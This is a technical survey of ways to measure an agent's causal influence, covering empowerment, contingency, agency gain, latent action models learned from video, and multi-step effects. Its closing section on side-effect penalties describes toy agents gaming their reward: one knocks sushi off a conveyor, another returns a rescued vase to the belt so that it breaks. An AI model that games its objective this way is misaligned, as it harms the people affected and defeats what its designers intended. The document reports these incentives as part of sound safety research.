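When the gripper touches the cube, "forward" pushes it 20 millimetres and the other actions leave it in place. Knowing that the action was "forward" makes the outcome four times as probable as it was without that knowledge, and knowing that it was one of the others makes the outcome 4/3 times as probable:

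C = ¼ × ln 4 + ¾ × ln(4/3) = 0.56

If the gripper holds the cube, each action leads to a different position, and the score rises to ln 4, or 1.39.

Seitzer and colleagues do not compare each action with a normal outcome or with doing nothing, so their score measures whether the agent can affect the cube, not whether the chosen action did. They prove that any policy that gives every action some chance leads to the same verdict on whether the score is zero, so they average over uniformly random actions. (As with the button and the lamp, the score can be zero even though every press changes the outcome.)

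To estimate the score, they train a neural network to predict the mean and variance of the object's next position from the state and action. They draw 64 random actions, average the 64 predicted distributions to get the prediction for when the action is unknown, and compute how far each distribution diverges from that average. The method needs a list of objects and their states, and assumes the agent observes everything relevant.

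### How well it detects influence

Seitzer and colleagues tested the score in two simulated tasks. In one, the agent hits an object to slide it along a line. In the other, called pick-and-place, a robot arm picks up an object and moves it. The table shows average precision, which is 1 if every state with influence scores higher than every state without it. Random scores would give about 0.45 in pick-and-place, because the agent had influence in 45.3 per cent of that task's test states.

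| Score | Sliding | Pick-and-place |
|---|---|---|
| Causal action influence | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Uncertainty about the object's next state | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Attention weights in a transformer network | 0.13 | 0.44 |
| Contact reported by the simulator | 0.78 | 0.77 |

The attention weights, which an earlier method used to detect influence, did no better than chance in the second task. Contact is a weaker sign of influence than it might seem, presumably because an arm can be close enough to move an object without touching it.

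The true labels for pick-and-place were approximate. Seitzer and colleagues mapped how far the arm could move in one step from 133,000 starting positions, and counted the object as within its influence if it lay inside the resulting ellipsoid. In one recording, the arm hovered near the object for several steps labeled as influence, but the score stayed low. Detection was also worse on recordings of random movement, where influence was much rarer.

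### Exploration, choice of action and replay

One of the score's three uses in training a robot is as a bonus for reaching situations in which the robot has influence. With this bonus as its only reward, the simulated arm learned within 2,000 episodes to grasp the object, lift it and hold it in the air, as expected if holding an object gives the highest score. When Seitzer and colleagues added the bonus to the task's own reward, the arm reached a 60 per cent success rate four times as fast as without it.

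The score can also guide exploration. The agent takes whichever of the 64 sampled actions has a predicted outcome furthest from the average, instead of acting at random. This roughly halved the experience needed.

The third use is to decide which past episodes to learn from again. Replaying episodes with more total influence more often made learning 1.5 to 2.5 times as fast as with a standard method that favours steps with large errors in the predicted reward. This replay method also worked on a rotating table that carried the object along, so the score did not simply favour episodes with a lot of movement. However, the state included how far the table was about to turn, so the model could predict the movement the table caused. All three uses together brought the arm to 95 per cent success in 3,000 episodes of the original task.

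### Swapping what the agent did not affect

Armengol Urpí, Bagatella and colleagues (2024) use low influence scores to create new training data in *Causal Action Influence Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation*. If the robot has no influence on a cabinet in two recorded steps, they copy the cabinet's state and its next state from one recording into the other. They call the results counterfactual, but the action stays the same and the surroundings change, so these are not counterfactual pairs in the sense used here.

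The aim is to stop a robot from learning accidental associations. In one test, the cabinet was always open in demonstrations of opening a microwave and always closed in demonstrations of moving a kettle. Armengol Urpí and colleagues then tested whether robots could open the microwave with the cabinet closed. A robot trained on the original data failed, while one trained with the swaps did as well as it did on the kettle task.

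In a larger kitchen test with unfamiliar arrangements, swapping raised success from 7 to 81 per cent for the kettle and from 1 to 75 per cent for the microwave. Success with swapping was only 13 or 14 per cent for a burner and a sliding cabinet, and almost zero for a light switch and a hinged cabinet. Armengol Urpí and colleagues suggest that the data lacked the arm movements needed to start those tasks from the initial position, and swapping objects cannot add those movements. In a task with two cubes, swapping helped when they used a fifth of the data but made little difference when they used all of it.

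The method assumes that objects rarely affect one another. It can also create impossible records, for example by placing a cube in the gripper's path without recording a collision. Armengol Urpí and colleagues accept a small fraction of such records, because checking the new combinations would mean applying the model to situations unlike its training data.

### Contingent regions

An earlier method detects influence on pixels instead of objects. *Investigating Contingency Awareness Using Atari 2600 Games* (Bellemare, Veness and Bowling, 2012) calls a pixel contingent if at least two actions would give it different colours in the next observation. This is the loosest definition of an effect, applied to each pixel separately. Choi and colleagues later used the same idea in ADM.

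Because Atari games are deterministic, Bellemare and colleagues could save a game, try every action and record which pixels differed. They used the results to train a classifier that predicts contingency from the colours around each pixel, in blocks of five by five pixels. Its average accuracy across 51 games was 96.9 per cent, but that figure overstates its performance if most of the screen is not contingent. Only 40 per cent of the pixels it marked as contingent actually were, and it found 57 per cent of all contingent pixels. They attribute these low figures to the coarse blocks, and report that the classifier still found the region around the player's character in every game that had one.

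Another version does not need to restore the game. It learns how likely each pixel is to change colour after each action, and marks a pixel if the probabilities for two actions differ enough. The best threshold was 0.1 in Space Invaders and 10 in Beam Rider, so no single value suited every game. With a compromise threshold of 4, the share of marked pixels that were contingent fell to 22 per cent.

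Knowing the character's location helped agents learn. Bellemare and colleagues added it to two ways of describing the screen and tested both on 46 new games. With one description, scores improved significantly in 17 games and fell in 7. With the other, they improved in 22 and fell in 6. The location was less useful in games where the whole view scrolls, because large parts of the screen then depend on the action.

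### Empowerment

Empowerment measures how much an agent could influence what it later observes. *Empowerment* (2013) defines it as the capacity of the channel from the agent's actions to its later sensor readings. For a single step,

empowerment = maximum over action probabilities p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

When the gripper touches the cube, the maximum for the cube's position alone is ln 2, or 0.69, which the agent reaches by pushing half the time. Choosing actions uniformly gave 0.56. Seitzer and colleagues point out that their score is a lower bound on empowerment and is easier to compute. The action probabilities that maximise empowerment serve only to score the state. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026), which applies empowerment to a person who shares an environment with a robot, notes that these probabilities do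 not model what the person will do.

Empowerment usually measures an agent's influence over everything it senses. The gripper's four actions lead to four different gripper positions, so its empowerment is ln 4 whether or not the cube is within reach. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) restricts the measure to certain parts of the state, but someone has to choose those parts.

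Empowerment over observations counts only the influence an agent can sense. *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) proves that it cannot exceed empowerment over the underlying state, and that finer sensing can raise empowerment over observations. A robot could therefore raise its score by cleaning its camera, without gaining more control over the cube.

When actions and outcomes are continuous and free of noise, the capacity can be infinite, so researchers add some noise. *C-STEP* (2026) shows that the score then contains the term −ln(ε√(2πe)), where ε is the standard deviation of the added noise. Halving a small ε adds 0.69 to the score of every state. This doesn't change the ranking of states, but the size of each score depends partly on how much noise the researcher chose to add.

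### Imagining that an object is absent

The measures so far vary the action. Chuck, Feng and colleagues vary which objects exist. In *Null Counterfactual Factor Interactions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Chuck, Feng and colleagues, 2025), one object interacts with another if the second would have behaved differently had the first been absent. Their forward model can hide any object from its input. It computes how probable the actual outcome was with the first object present and with it hidden, and reports an interaction if

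ln P(outcome | object present) − ln P(outcome | object hidden) > 1

so the object's presence must make the outcome at least 2.7 times as probable.

The model needs to learn what happens when objects are missing, ideally from recordings in which they are missing. In their robot tests, Chuck and colleagues instead simulated absence by hiding objects at random during training. Where an object's own state was enough to predict its next state, they assumed that nothing was interacting with it and hid other objects. This assumption is reasonable for a ball rolling undisturbed, but less so for a cube that a gripper holds still in the air. The cube's own state may be enough to predict that it will stay there, so the model could learn that the cube would float without the gripper.

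Hiding an object can also give the model an unfamiliar input. The model then assigns a low probability to the actual outcome, and an interaction is falsely detected. Chuck and colleagues reduce this problem by retraining the forward model on inputs in which they hide the objects it currently classifies as irrelevant.

In tests on samples in which half the cases were interactions, the method misjudged 7.2 per cent of cases in a simulated kitchen, compared with 19.7 per cent for the best alternative. Its advantage was small in a block-pushing task, where it misjudged 5.1 per cent and the best alternative misjudged 6.2 per cent. When up to six causes acted on each variable, every method misjudged at least a quarter of the cases.

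They then used the test to filter training data. Many robots, like CEHRL's agent, count a failed attempt as a success at whatever it achieved. If a robot never touches a block, the attempt can then count as a success at leaving the block where it was. Keeping only attempts in which the robot's actions influenced the block made learning up to four times as efficient.

### Agency gain

Ye (2026), in *From Prediction to Self*, measures how much an agent's knowledge of its own action improves its predictions. One predictor receives the agent's internal state and its action, and the other receives only the internal state:

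agency gain = squared error without the action − squared error with it

For the gripper touching the cube, the best prediction without knowing the action is the average movement, 5 millimetres. That prediction is off by 15 millimetres after a push and by 5 otherwise, so the agency gain is ¼ × 15² + ¾ × 5² = 75 square millimetres. This gain equals the average squared output of CEN's controlled branch at its exact solution.

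Ye tested the measure on four fluctuating signals, one of which the agent could shift. As a check, he gave the first predictor zero instead of the agent's action, while the real action still affected the signal, and measured how much the error grew. The first row of the table comes from a single run, and each of the others is an average over five runs.

| How the agent chose actions | Error removed by knowing the action | Error after zeroing the action input |
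|---|---|---|
| At random, before learning a policy | 98.8% | 0.95 times normal |
| By testing four candidate actions at each step | 84.1% | 16.6 times |
| By training directly on agency gain | −4.9% | 16.3 times |
| By training on disagreement between the predictors | 0.4% | 141.5 times |

Neither column is reliable alone. In the first row, the predictor had learned the effects of actions, but the untrained policy produced actions close to zero during the check, so removing them changed little. In the last two rows, the agent settled on an almost constant action. The second predictor learned to predict that action's effect, which removed the gain, but zeroing the input still caused a large error in the first predictor. Agency gain therefore measures how much variation in the agent's actions helps prediction, and training an agent to maximise it can remove that variation.

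The tests were also easy because the action always shifted the same signal by the same rule, so they do not show whether agency gain can detect when an agent gains or loses influence. Agency gain also depends on the signal's scale. Knowing the action removed 99.5 per cent of the error on a chaotic signal, but Ye attributes the higher figure to the signal's smaller amplitude, not to a stronger effect.

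### One cube, five measures

The gripper and cube example shows how the measures give different results. In the last row of the table, the gripper has jammed but is holding back a cube on a slope. All values are calculated assuming the models are correct.

| Situation | Causal action influence on the cube | Are the cube's pixels contingent? | Empowerment over the whole scene | Would removing the gripper change the cube's movement? | Agency gain for the cube (mm²) |
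|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube out of reach | 0 | no | 1.39 | no | 0 |
| Touching, random actions | 0.56 | yes | 1.39 | only during a push | 75 |
| Touching, agent always stays | 0.56 | yes | 1.39 | no | 0 |
| Jammed gripper holds back cube | 0 | no | 0 | yes | 0 |

An agent should use causal action influence or contingent regions, which give the same answer in the second and third rows, to find where it could learn to push. Agency gain depends on what the agent usually does, and the removal test depends on what happened in a particular step. In the last row, the gripper's choice of action makes no difference, but its presence keeps the cube from sliding, so doing nothing is different from being absent.

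Chuck and colleagues counted contact as the true sign of an interaction in their robot tests. The third row would be an interaction by that standard, but not by their own definition.

### Noise, model error and rare actions

Noise can make influence look small in measures that use probabilities. If the standard deviation of the cube's next position rises from 1 to 20 millimetres, a push still moves the cube 20 millimetres on average, but causal action influence falls from 0.56 to about 0.09. The agency gain stays at 75. Very little noise can make a small influence look large. If the standard deviation were 0.01 millimetres, a nudge of 0.1 millimetres would score 0.56, the same as the original push. Causal action influence therefore measures how distinguishable the outcomes are, not necessarily how far the agent can move something.

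Errors in a model can look like influence. Suppose the cube is out of reach, but the network's predicted positions for it still vary between actions with a standard deviation of half a millimetre. If the network predicts noise of 1 millimetre, the score is about 0.11, higher than for the noisy cube that the gripper can push. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes objective empowerment, computed from the environment's true probabilities, from subjective empowerment, computed from the agent's beliefs about them. Every score from a learned model is subjective in this sense. A model can also miss influence that exists, and Seitzer and colleagues found that their networks sometimes had difficulty learning how actions affect objects.

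How actions are chosen matters most when few of them have any effect. If only one action in a hundred would move the cube, causal action influence falls to 0.056. A random sample of 64 actions would miss that one 53 per cent of the time, giving an estimate of zero. This could be one reason the score stayed low while the arm hovered near the object, although Seitzer and colleagues suspect the model is the cause. Empowerment over the cube would still be 0.69, because the maximisation can give the rare action half the probability, provided the forward model was trained on enough examples of that action to predict its result.

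## Inferring hidden actions from video

Latent action models try to recover actions from video in which nobody recorded them. An inverse model turns two successive frames, x and x′, into a code z, which is a short list of numbers or one of a few symbols. A forward model then tries to rebuild x′ from x and z. Training adjusts both models together to minimise

loss = average of ‖x′ − forward(x, z)‖²

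where ‖…‖² adds up the squared errors over all the pixels. The forward model already has the first frame, and the code is too small to hold the whole of the second, so the code should end up describing what changed between them. The hope is that this description matches the action. An inverse model trained on recorded actions has the right answer to aim for, but here the only target is the next picture, which the spider's step changes too.

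If the codes do match actions, ordinary video can help train robots. *Segment to Focus* (Fechner, Adnan et al., 2026) describes the usual procedure. After the two models are trained, every pair of frames gets a code, and a policy learns to predict that code from the current frame. Another network then learns from a small set of action-labelled data to turn codes into motor commands. The codes can also control a world model, which generates the next frame for whichever code a user picks.

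### From CLASP to Genie

*Learning What You Can Do Before Doing Anything* (Rybkin, Pertsch and colleagues, 2018) introduced an early version called CLASP, based on the observation that the agent is the main source of change in a video of it acting. Training penalised the code for carrying information and also required codes to combine. A network merged the codes of several successive steps into one, and the forward model had to predict the last frame from the merged code and the first frame. The merging network was not given the frames in between, so codes that described a scene's appearance would have been little use to it.

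In a test on a simulated arm with one joint, CLASP learned from a few labelled videos how real actions corresponded to codes, then predicted the arm's angle with an average error of 2.9 degrees. The error was 2.6 degrees for a model trained on actions throughout and 22.6 degrees for a model without the merging step. In a variant of the task, each video had a different photograph behind the arm, but the photograph did not move, so the arm still caused all the change.

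*What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?* (Zhang, Pearce and colleagues, 2025) traces the current design to LAPO (Schmidt and Jiang, 2023), which reduced the method to the inverse and forward models described above. Many later systems kept this structure but chose each code from a fixed list. One of them, Genie (Bruce and colleagues, 2024), used the codes to control a world model.

### A linear model records the largest changes

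Zhang and colleagues asked what such a model learns when the video also contains changes that the agent did not cause. They assumed that these changes simply add up:

x′ = x + q + ε

Here q is the controlled effect and ε is the background change. They also made both models linear, so that

z = Cx + Dx′

prediction = Ax + Bz

where A, B, C and D are matrices that training adjusts. Substituting the first equation into the others gives

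prediction − x′ = (A + BC + BD − I)x + (BD − I)(q + ε)

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. If the changes are uncorrelated with the current frame, the squared sizes of the two terms add up on average. Training can make the first term zero by choosing A, which leaves

loss = average of ‖(BD − I)(q + ε)‖²

D compresses the total change into the code, and B expands it again. The best compression of this kind is given by principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. Because q and ε appear in the loss only as a sum, the loss gives no extra weight to the agent's share of the change.

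Suppose the action moves a point horizontally with variance 1, a distractor independently moves it vertically with variance 4, and the code is a single number. If the code records the action, the forward model can't predict the vertical movement, and the loss is 4. If the code records the distractor, the loss is only 1. The code with the lowest loss therefore records the distractor and contains no information about the action.

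A one-number code can record the distractor's movement instead of the agent's even if the distractor moves no more than the agent. The loss sums errors over pixels, so a distractor whose changes are equally large in each pixel but cover four times as many pixels has four times the variance. With a two-number code, the loss falls to zero and the code records both movements. Labelled data can later be used to extract the action from this code, but until then a policy trained to predict the codes is also being trained to predict the distractor.

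Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with eight-dimensional actions. When another agent's effects had half the standard deviation of the controlled effects, the code recorded the controlled effects first, and a code of eight numbers worked best. When the other agent's effects had twice the standard deviation of the controlled effects, the code recorded the other agent's effects first, and no code size excluded them.

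Independent noise in every pixel, such as sensor noise, did little harm, even at half the intensity of the controlled effects. It adds the same variance in every direction, so it doesn't change which directions vary most. For example, if two directions have variances of 1 and 4, adding noise of variance 9 to both raises them to 10 and 13, and the second direction still varies more. Organised movement, such as a passer-by or a shaking camera, therefore causes more trouble than independent pixel noise.

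The code can also contain information about the scene that is unrelated to change, because the forward model can subtract whatever the first frame already shows. The same action may then have different codes in different places. One remedy is to apply one random crop to both frames for the inverse model and a different random crop to both frames for the forward model. In the linear model, the equivalent procedure makes the code depend only on x′ − x, which removes the static scene but not the moving distractor.

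### Why a varied policy helps

The derivation assumed that the agent's actions did not depend on what the frame showed. But people who demonstrate a task usually act on what they see, so the forward model can predict part of their action from the first frame, and the code has to carry only the part it can't predict.

Suppose an expert's action is 0.8g + 0.6r, where g is something visible in the frame, r is random, and each has variance 1. The action's total variance is 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, but the forward model can predict 0.8g from the frame, so recording the action in the code reduces the loss by only 0.36. A one-number code would record the action over a distractor of variance 0.3, but would record a distractor of variance 0.5 instead of the action. If the agent acted at random with the same variance of 1, the code would record the action in both cases.

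In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, codes contained less information about the action as the policy became more predictable. CEN's controlled branch similarly loses habitual pushes because its normal branch can predict them without the action. Zhang and colleagues recommend recordings with more random behaviour, and suggest that expert demonstrations may not be enough. This could limit learning from existing video, most of which shows people doing things they know how to do.

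The code leaves out predictable background changes for the same reason. If the spider always crept clockwise round the edge of the glass, the forward model could predict its next cell from the first frame. A latent action therefore describes the part of a change that the model cannot predict from the first frame, whether or not the agent caused it.

### How the next frame leaks into the code

Lee and colleagues extended this analysis to the Ex-BMDP, in which an endogenous state s and an exogenous state ξ together produce the picture h(s, ξ). They divide the change into

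controlled effect = h(s′, ξ) − h(s, ξ)

background change = h(s′, ξ′) − h(s′, ξ)

The first line changes the agent's part of the world while holding the background fixed, and the second then changes the background. The two lines add up to x′ − x.

The forward model receives only the first frame and the code. The new exogenous state, ξ′, affects only the second frame, so the prediction can reflect new information about ξ′ only if the code carries it. Lee and colleagues prove that in the linear model, the best possible code always depends on ξ′ if the background varies in every direction of the observation. They call this future leakage. Without that condition, the code may not depend on ξ′. In the two-dimensional case, for example, a distractor with variance 0.25 that moved the point only vertically would not affect a one-number code. If it also moved the point horizontally, the code would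 mix that movement with the action.

They then looked for leakage in LAPA, a latent action model for robots, using video from a collection called Bridge V2. A second dataset contained the same recordings with a simulated robot of a different make drawn in place of the original, performing the same actions. The test had three steps:

1. Take the original first frame and the redrawn second frame, and infer a code from this mixed pair.
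2. Give the forward model the original first frame and this code.
3. Compare its prediction with both versions of the second frame.

If the code contained only the action, the prediction should show the original robot after its movement. Instead, the predicted robot looked like the redrawn one. Lee and colleagues compared the prediction with both versions of the second frame. Measured against the original, its mean squared error was about 5.4 times that of a prediction made with the normal code (7.3 decibels worse). Measured against the redrawn frame, its error was only about 1.5 times that of a prediction made entirely from redrawn frames (1.9 decibels worse).

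This is good evidence that LAPA's code carries the appearance of the second frame as well as the movement. It is weaker evidence about distractors, because the "exogenous state" that Lee and colleagues swapped was the robot's own body. A robot doesn't change into a different make between two frames of a real video, so the inverse model also had to encode a kind of change that would not normally appear in its input. The test does not measure how much of a passer-by's movement the code would contain.

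### What the remedies bring in from outside

Video alone may not determine which moving thing is the agent, as Misra and colleagues' identical mazes show. The main remedies all add information about this from another source.

The most direct source is a small number of action labels. Training then also penalises errors in predicting the true action from the code:

loss = rebuilding error + w × error in the predicted action

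In the two-dimensional case, a code has a loss of 4 if it records the action and 1 + w if it records the distractor, so the best code records the action when w exceeds 3. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, labelling 1 per cent of the data was enough for the code to capture the action, even with a distractor that it had previously captured instead.

Labels don't necessarily remove background information from the whole code. Lee and colleagues prove that labels make the code consistent across backgrounds, but their proof covers the whole code only if the label has at least as many numbers as the code. If an action has 7 numbers and the code has 32, at least 25 independent directions in the code have no effect on the predicted action, and these can still carry information about the background.

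According to Fechner and colleagues, Nikulin and colleagues found in 2025 that enlarging the code, training the inverse model over several steps, or altering the images at random did not stop distractors from contaminating the code. Adding true action labels during training could close the gap, but Fechner and colleagues wanted to avoid using labels at this stage. Their method, MaskLAM, uses SAM 2.1, a pretrained model that outlines objects in video, and counts the forward model's errors only on the agent's pixels. A person draws a box around the agent in the first frame to identify it.

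The MaskLAM paper compares its method with its own runs of other methods. One trains the code to predict optical flow, an estimate of how each part of the picture moves, in the masked region. Another first divides the picture into objects. The tests used simulated bodies with a video background, changing colours and a shifting camera, and simulated robot arms with only a video background. The error columns give a linear probe's error in predicting the true action, where 1 is no better than guessing the average. The other columns give performance relative to the expert in the videos.

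| Method | Bodies: error | Bodies: return | Arms: error | Arms: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAPO, video only | 0.51 | 8% | 0.31 | 64% |
| 128,000 action labels | 0.22 | 57% | 0.14 | 78% |
| Optical flow | 0.51 | 9% | 0.45 | 58% |
| Division into objects | 0.66 | 5% | 0.25 | 83% |
| MaskLAM with SAM 2.1 | 0.23 | 36% | 0.09 | 83% |

Masks and labels both made the action much easier to recover. On the simulated bodies, the two methods had similar errors, but the policy trained with labels performed far better. Fechner and colleagues suggest that the codes learned with labels work better when the policy makes mistakes and reaches situations that are not in the videos.

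MaskLAM was robust to poor masks. Its error barely rose when the researchers hid up to three quarters of the agent, but without the masked loss, the error more than doubled when they hid that much. However, a mask around the agent leaves out the agent's effects on other things. In the grid world, the forward model would not be penalized for failing to predict the box's movement, so the method could recover the action while ignoring part of the change the agent controls. A mask also can't remove camera movement completely, because when the camera moves, the agent's own pixels move too.

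The evidence on optical flow conflicts. In Fechner and colleagues' tests, it barely improved on LAPO with simulated bodies and did worse with the arms. Lee and colleagues, using their own implementation, found that it raised the average return on a simulated running cheetah from 5 to 18 per cent. Their other remedies reached 15 or 16 per cent, so all the policies remained poor. Rybkin and colleagues had cautioned in 2018 that the same action can produce different flows. For example, an arm that turns a quarter-circle anticlockwise from 12 o'clock produces a different flow from one that makes the same turn from 3 o'clock.

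A second recording of the same action with a different background also provides information. The inverse model infers a code from one recording, and the forward model uses it to predict the next frame of the other. In the two-dimensional case, if the distractors in the two recordings are independent, a code that records the first distractor does not help predict the second, so its loss is 5, the total variance. A code that records the action has a loss of 4, so minimizing the loss now favors recording the action.

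MVP-LAM, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, applies this idea to several cameras filming the same scene. It discourages encoding anything specific to one camera. But if both cameras can see a passer-by, that person's movement is not independent between the recordings, so there would still be a reason to include it in the code.

The last remedy is to replace pixels with features from a pretrained vision model. Lee and colleagues show that

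average size of background change = how often ξ changes × average visible size of each change

where sizes are squared distances. The world determines how often the background changes, but the vision model affects how much each change alters the representation. If the background changes on one step in five and each change has size 10, the average is 2. A vision model that halves the distances would reduce it to 0.5.

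Lee and colleagues compared three remedies on Bridge V2, training each model from scratch five times. The first column gives the error of a linear probe for the robot's hand movement. The second shows the results of repeating the swap test, where a positive number means the prediction was closer to the redrawn frame than to the original.

| Training | Error in hand movement | Swap test (decibels) |
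|---|---|---|
| Video only | 0.42 | +0.7 |
| With action labels | 0.12 | −4.0 |
| With pairs of recordings | 0.36 | −3.2 |
| With DINOv2, a pretrained vision model | 0.32 | −3.4 |

All three remedies largely stopped the code from copying the redrawn robot, but only the labels greatly improved what it recorded about the movement. Keeping unwanted information out of a code therefore doesn't ensure that it contains the action.

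### Three systems from November 2026

Recent systems start from large models pretrained on large amounts of video. Three of them, all from November 2026, produce codes that transfer movements well from one scene to another. But these codes capture movement in general, often including the camera's, and the main experiments do not test whether they leave out movement the agent did not cause.

*OnlyAct* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) deliberately defines an action as any change between two frames that the agent or the camera causes. The method adapts V-JEPA 2, a pretrained video model, by teaching it which pairs of frames should have similar codes. When the camera is still, the method uses optical flow to cut out whatever is moving and paste it into a different scene. The original and altered pairs should have similar codes, while pairs from other moments in the same video should have different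 ones.

This procedure teaches the model to ignore the scene, but not to distinguish the agent from other moving things. If a person walks behind a robot arm, optical flow can mark both, and both then stay in the training example. When the camera moves, the system changes only the colours, so the camera's movement stays in the example. About 43 per cent of the training examples used the cut-out method.

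OnlyAct's codes were nevertheless much more informative about the true actions than earlier ones. On 12 datasets with continuous actions, a linear probe on its codes explained an average of 49 per cent of the variation in those actions, compared with 21 per cent for the best earlier latent action model and 35 per cent for V-JEPA 2 without the extra training. Three of these datasets record camera navigation, so a model had to encode the camera's movement to do well on them.

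*One Prior, Two Dynamics* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents O²LaF, which builds both the inverse and the forward model from a pretrained video generator. Such generators learn to turn noisy frames into clean ones. With only a little noise, the forward model could recover the clean frame without using the code, so Jiang and colleagues emphasise training with heavy noise.

To test whether O²LaF's codes capture camera movement, the researchers froze the inverse model and trained a small network to recognise 15 categories of movement, such as panning left or zooming in, from the codes alone. The network reached an average precision of 81 out of 100, compared with 63 for a language and vision model with 72 billion parameters that had been fine-tuned for the task. The codes therefore contain detailed information about camera movement.

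Whether this is a fault depends on who controls the camera. Camera movement is part of what a person controls by walking if they are wearing the camera, but it is background change if a bystander is filming a robot. The frames can look alike in both cases, and O²LaF's training includes no information about which case applies.

Jiang and colleagues also tried V-JEPA 2 as the starting point for the inverse model. In first-person video, it recognised 88.6 per cent of navigation controls correctly, against 88.0 per cent for the video generator. But a linear probe could recover much of the original scene's average colour from its codes, and when the researchers transferred a movement to a new scene, some of the old scene's appearance carried over. OnlyAct's extra training addresses this weakness, and a decoder had more difficulty rebuilding the next frame from OnlyAct's codes than from those of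 the unadapted model.

*World Models as Native Latent Action Models* (Li, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) presents the third system, Native LAM, which uses one pretrained world model as both the inverse and the forward model. Such a model can already generate a plausible future from the first frame, and in an early test the code did not affect its output. In one example, it predicted that a robot's arm would move towards a cup, whether the code came from a clip of the arm grasping a tissue or from a still picture.

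To prevent this, Li and colleagues train on pairs of clips that play the same video from the same frame at different timings. One copy may pause, speed up or stand still. The model receives the same first frame and noise for both, so only the code can account for the difference. But retiming a clip also retimes the passers-by and the camera, so these pairs tend to make the code record all movement.

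Native LAM also uses action labels, from 2 of its 46 video sources. For these, the code must predict how the robot's hand moves, which favours information about the robot over information about its surroundings. On a benchmark that predicts robot actions from frozen codes, its average error was 0.25, compared with 0.37 for the best earlier latent action model. A code that also recorded the camera's movement could score just as well, because the actions can be predicted without using that information.

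Li and colleagues then used the codes to pretrain a robot policy. In 30 attempts at each task, the robot stacked three blocks 23 times and put a pair of shoes in a box 27 times. A policy with the same inputs but without this pretraining succeeded 20 and 24 times. Li and colleagues left measuring the contribution of the action labels to future work, so it isn't clear how much of Native LAM's accuracy comes from video alone.

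## Influence that unfolds over many steps

One-step comparisons miss delayed effects, such as the later movement of a pushed cart in Cartpole, so adding them up can give the wrong total. Suppose a cart stands still on a track without friction, and its position and velocity change as follows:

position′ = position + velocity

velocity′ = velocity + push

The agent pushes once, with strength 1, and then does nothing. At every step, the cart's next position is the same as if the agent had done nothing at that step. Every one-step effect on position is therefore zero, and so is their sum. Yet after ten steps, the cart is nine metres from where it would have been without the push.

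Influence can also spread through other objects. If an agent tips the first of ten dominoes, it may be standing still when the last one falls, so in a one-step comparison that fall looks like part of the background. Prevention is even harder to detect. If an agent lifts a vase off a conveyor belt, the vase is whole before and after, and the difference between acting and not acting appears only when the vase would have dropped off the end.

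Effects do add up if one measures them all at the same later time. In a deterministic world, let Y(a₁, …, aₙ) be the outcome after n actions, and define the contribution of action t as

cₜ = Y(a₁, …, aₜ, ∅, …, ∅) − Y(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, ∅, …, ∅)

The contributions add up to Y(a₁, …, aₙ) − Y(∅, …, ∅), the effect of the whole sequence, because all the other terms cancel. The push then contributes nine metres. But each action's share of the total can depend on the order of the actions. If a safe opens only after the agent has turned two keys, the second key turned gets all the credit. If either key would have been enough, the first one does.

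### Doing nothing for many steps

Wilkins and Stathis suggest extending their null-action method by comparing an action followed by null actions with null actions throughout:

δₙ(a|x) = E[Xₙ after a, ∅, …, ∅] − E[Xₙ after ∅, ∅, …, ∅]

Xₙ is the observation n steps later, and both sequences contain n actions. They left testing this proposal for future work.

An action's effect over many steps depends on what the agent is assumed to do afterward. Suppose a robot steps one cell off its route. If it then does nothing, it is still one cell off ten steps later, but if it follows its usual policy, it returns to the route and the effect disappears. Defining a multi-step effect therefore requires specifying what the agent does after the action, as well as the alternative the action is compared with.

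A learned one-step forward model can estimate δₙ by taking its own predictions as input for the next step, but its errors then compound. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a bound for deterministic worlds:

error after k steps ≤ ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹)

Here ε is the largest one-step error, and L limits the factor by which the true dynamics can multiply the distance between two states in one step. If ε is 1 millimetre, the bound after 20 steps is just under 2 millimetres for L = 0.5, 20 millimetres for L = 1, and 187 millimetres for L = 1.2. *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (Lambert and Pister, 2022) used simulated and real data and found that a system's underlying dynamics were the strongest factor in the size of long-term errors.

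Estimating a controlled effect requires two such predictions, so its error can be up to twice the bound. The bound also assumes that the one-step error stays below ε in every state the predictions reach. A long run of null actions can easily break that assumption. In Cartpole, for example, the pole soon falls if the agent does nothing, and a log from a skilled agent contains few falling poles.

*Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (2019) instead trains a model to predict the state several steps ahead directly from the current state and the whole sequence of actions. This avoids feeding predictions back into the model, but the data may not contain the needed sequence. For example, an agent that chooses at random among five actions, one of which is doing nothing, will do nothing ten times in a row about once in 9.8 million attempts.

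### Three baselines for side effects

Researchers have studied these comparisons most closely in work on side effects, which are changes that an agent makes but its task does not require. A designer who rewards a robot for carrying a box across a room may forget to penalise it for breaking a vase on the way. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, add a general penalty:

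total reward = task reward − β · d(s; s′)

Here s is the state after the agent's action, s′ is a baseline state, d measures how far s deviates from s′, and β sets the size of the penalty. They compare three baselines:

- The starting-state baseline is the state in which the agent began.
- The initial-inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start.
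- The stepwise-inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action.

In the Sushi world, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent has to reach a goal square, and it can get there equally fast with or without knocking the dish off the belt. With the starting-state baseline, the eaten sushi counts as a deviation although the agent didn't cause it, so the agent can reduce its penalty by knocking the dish off the belt before the person eats it. Both inaction baselines avoid this, because the person would also have eaten the sushi if the agent had done nothing.

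In the Vase world, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. Under the initial-inaction baseline, the rescued vase counts as a deviation because the vase breaks in the baseline world. Suppose it would have broken at step 4 of a 20-step episode, and the agent loses one point for each later step in which the vase is whole. The agent then loses 16 points if it leaves the vase safe. It scores higher by collecting its reward, putting the vase back on the belt and letting it break.

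The stepwise baseline removes this incentive. Once the vase is off the belt, it would stay whole if the agent did nothing, so the agent receives no penalty for leaving it there.

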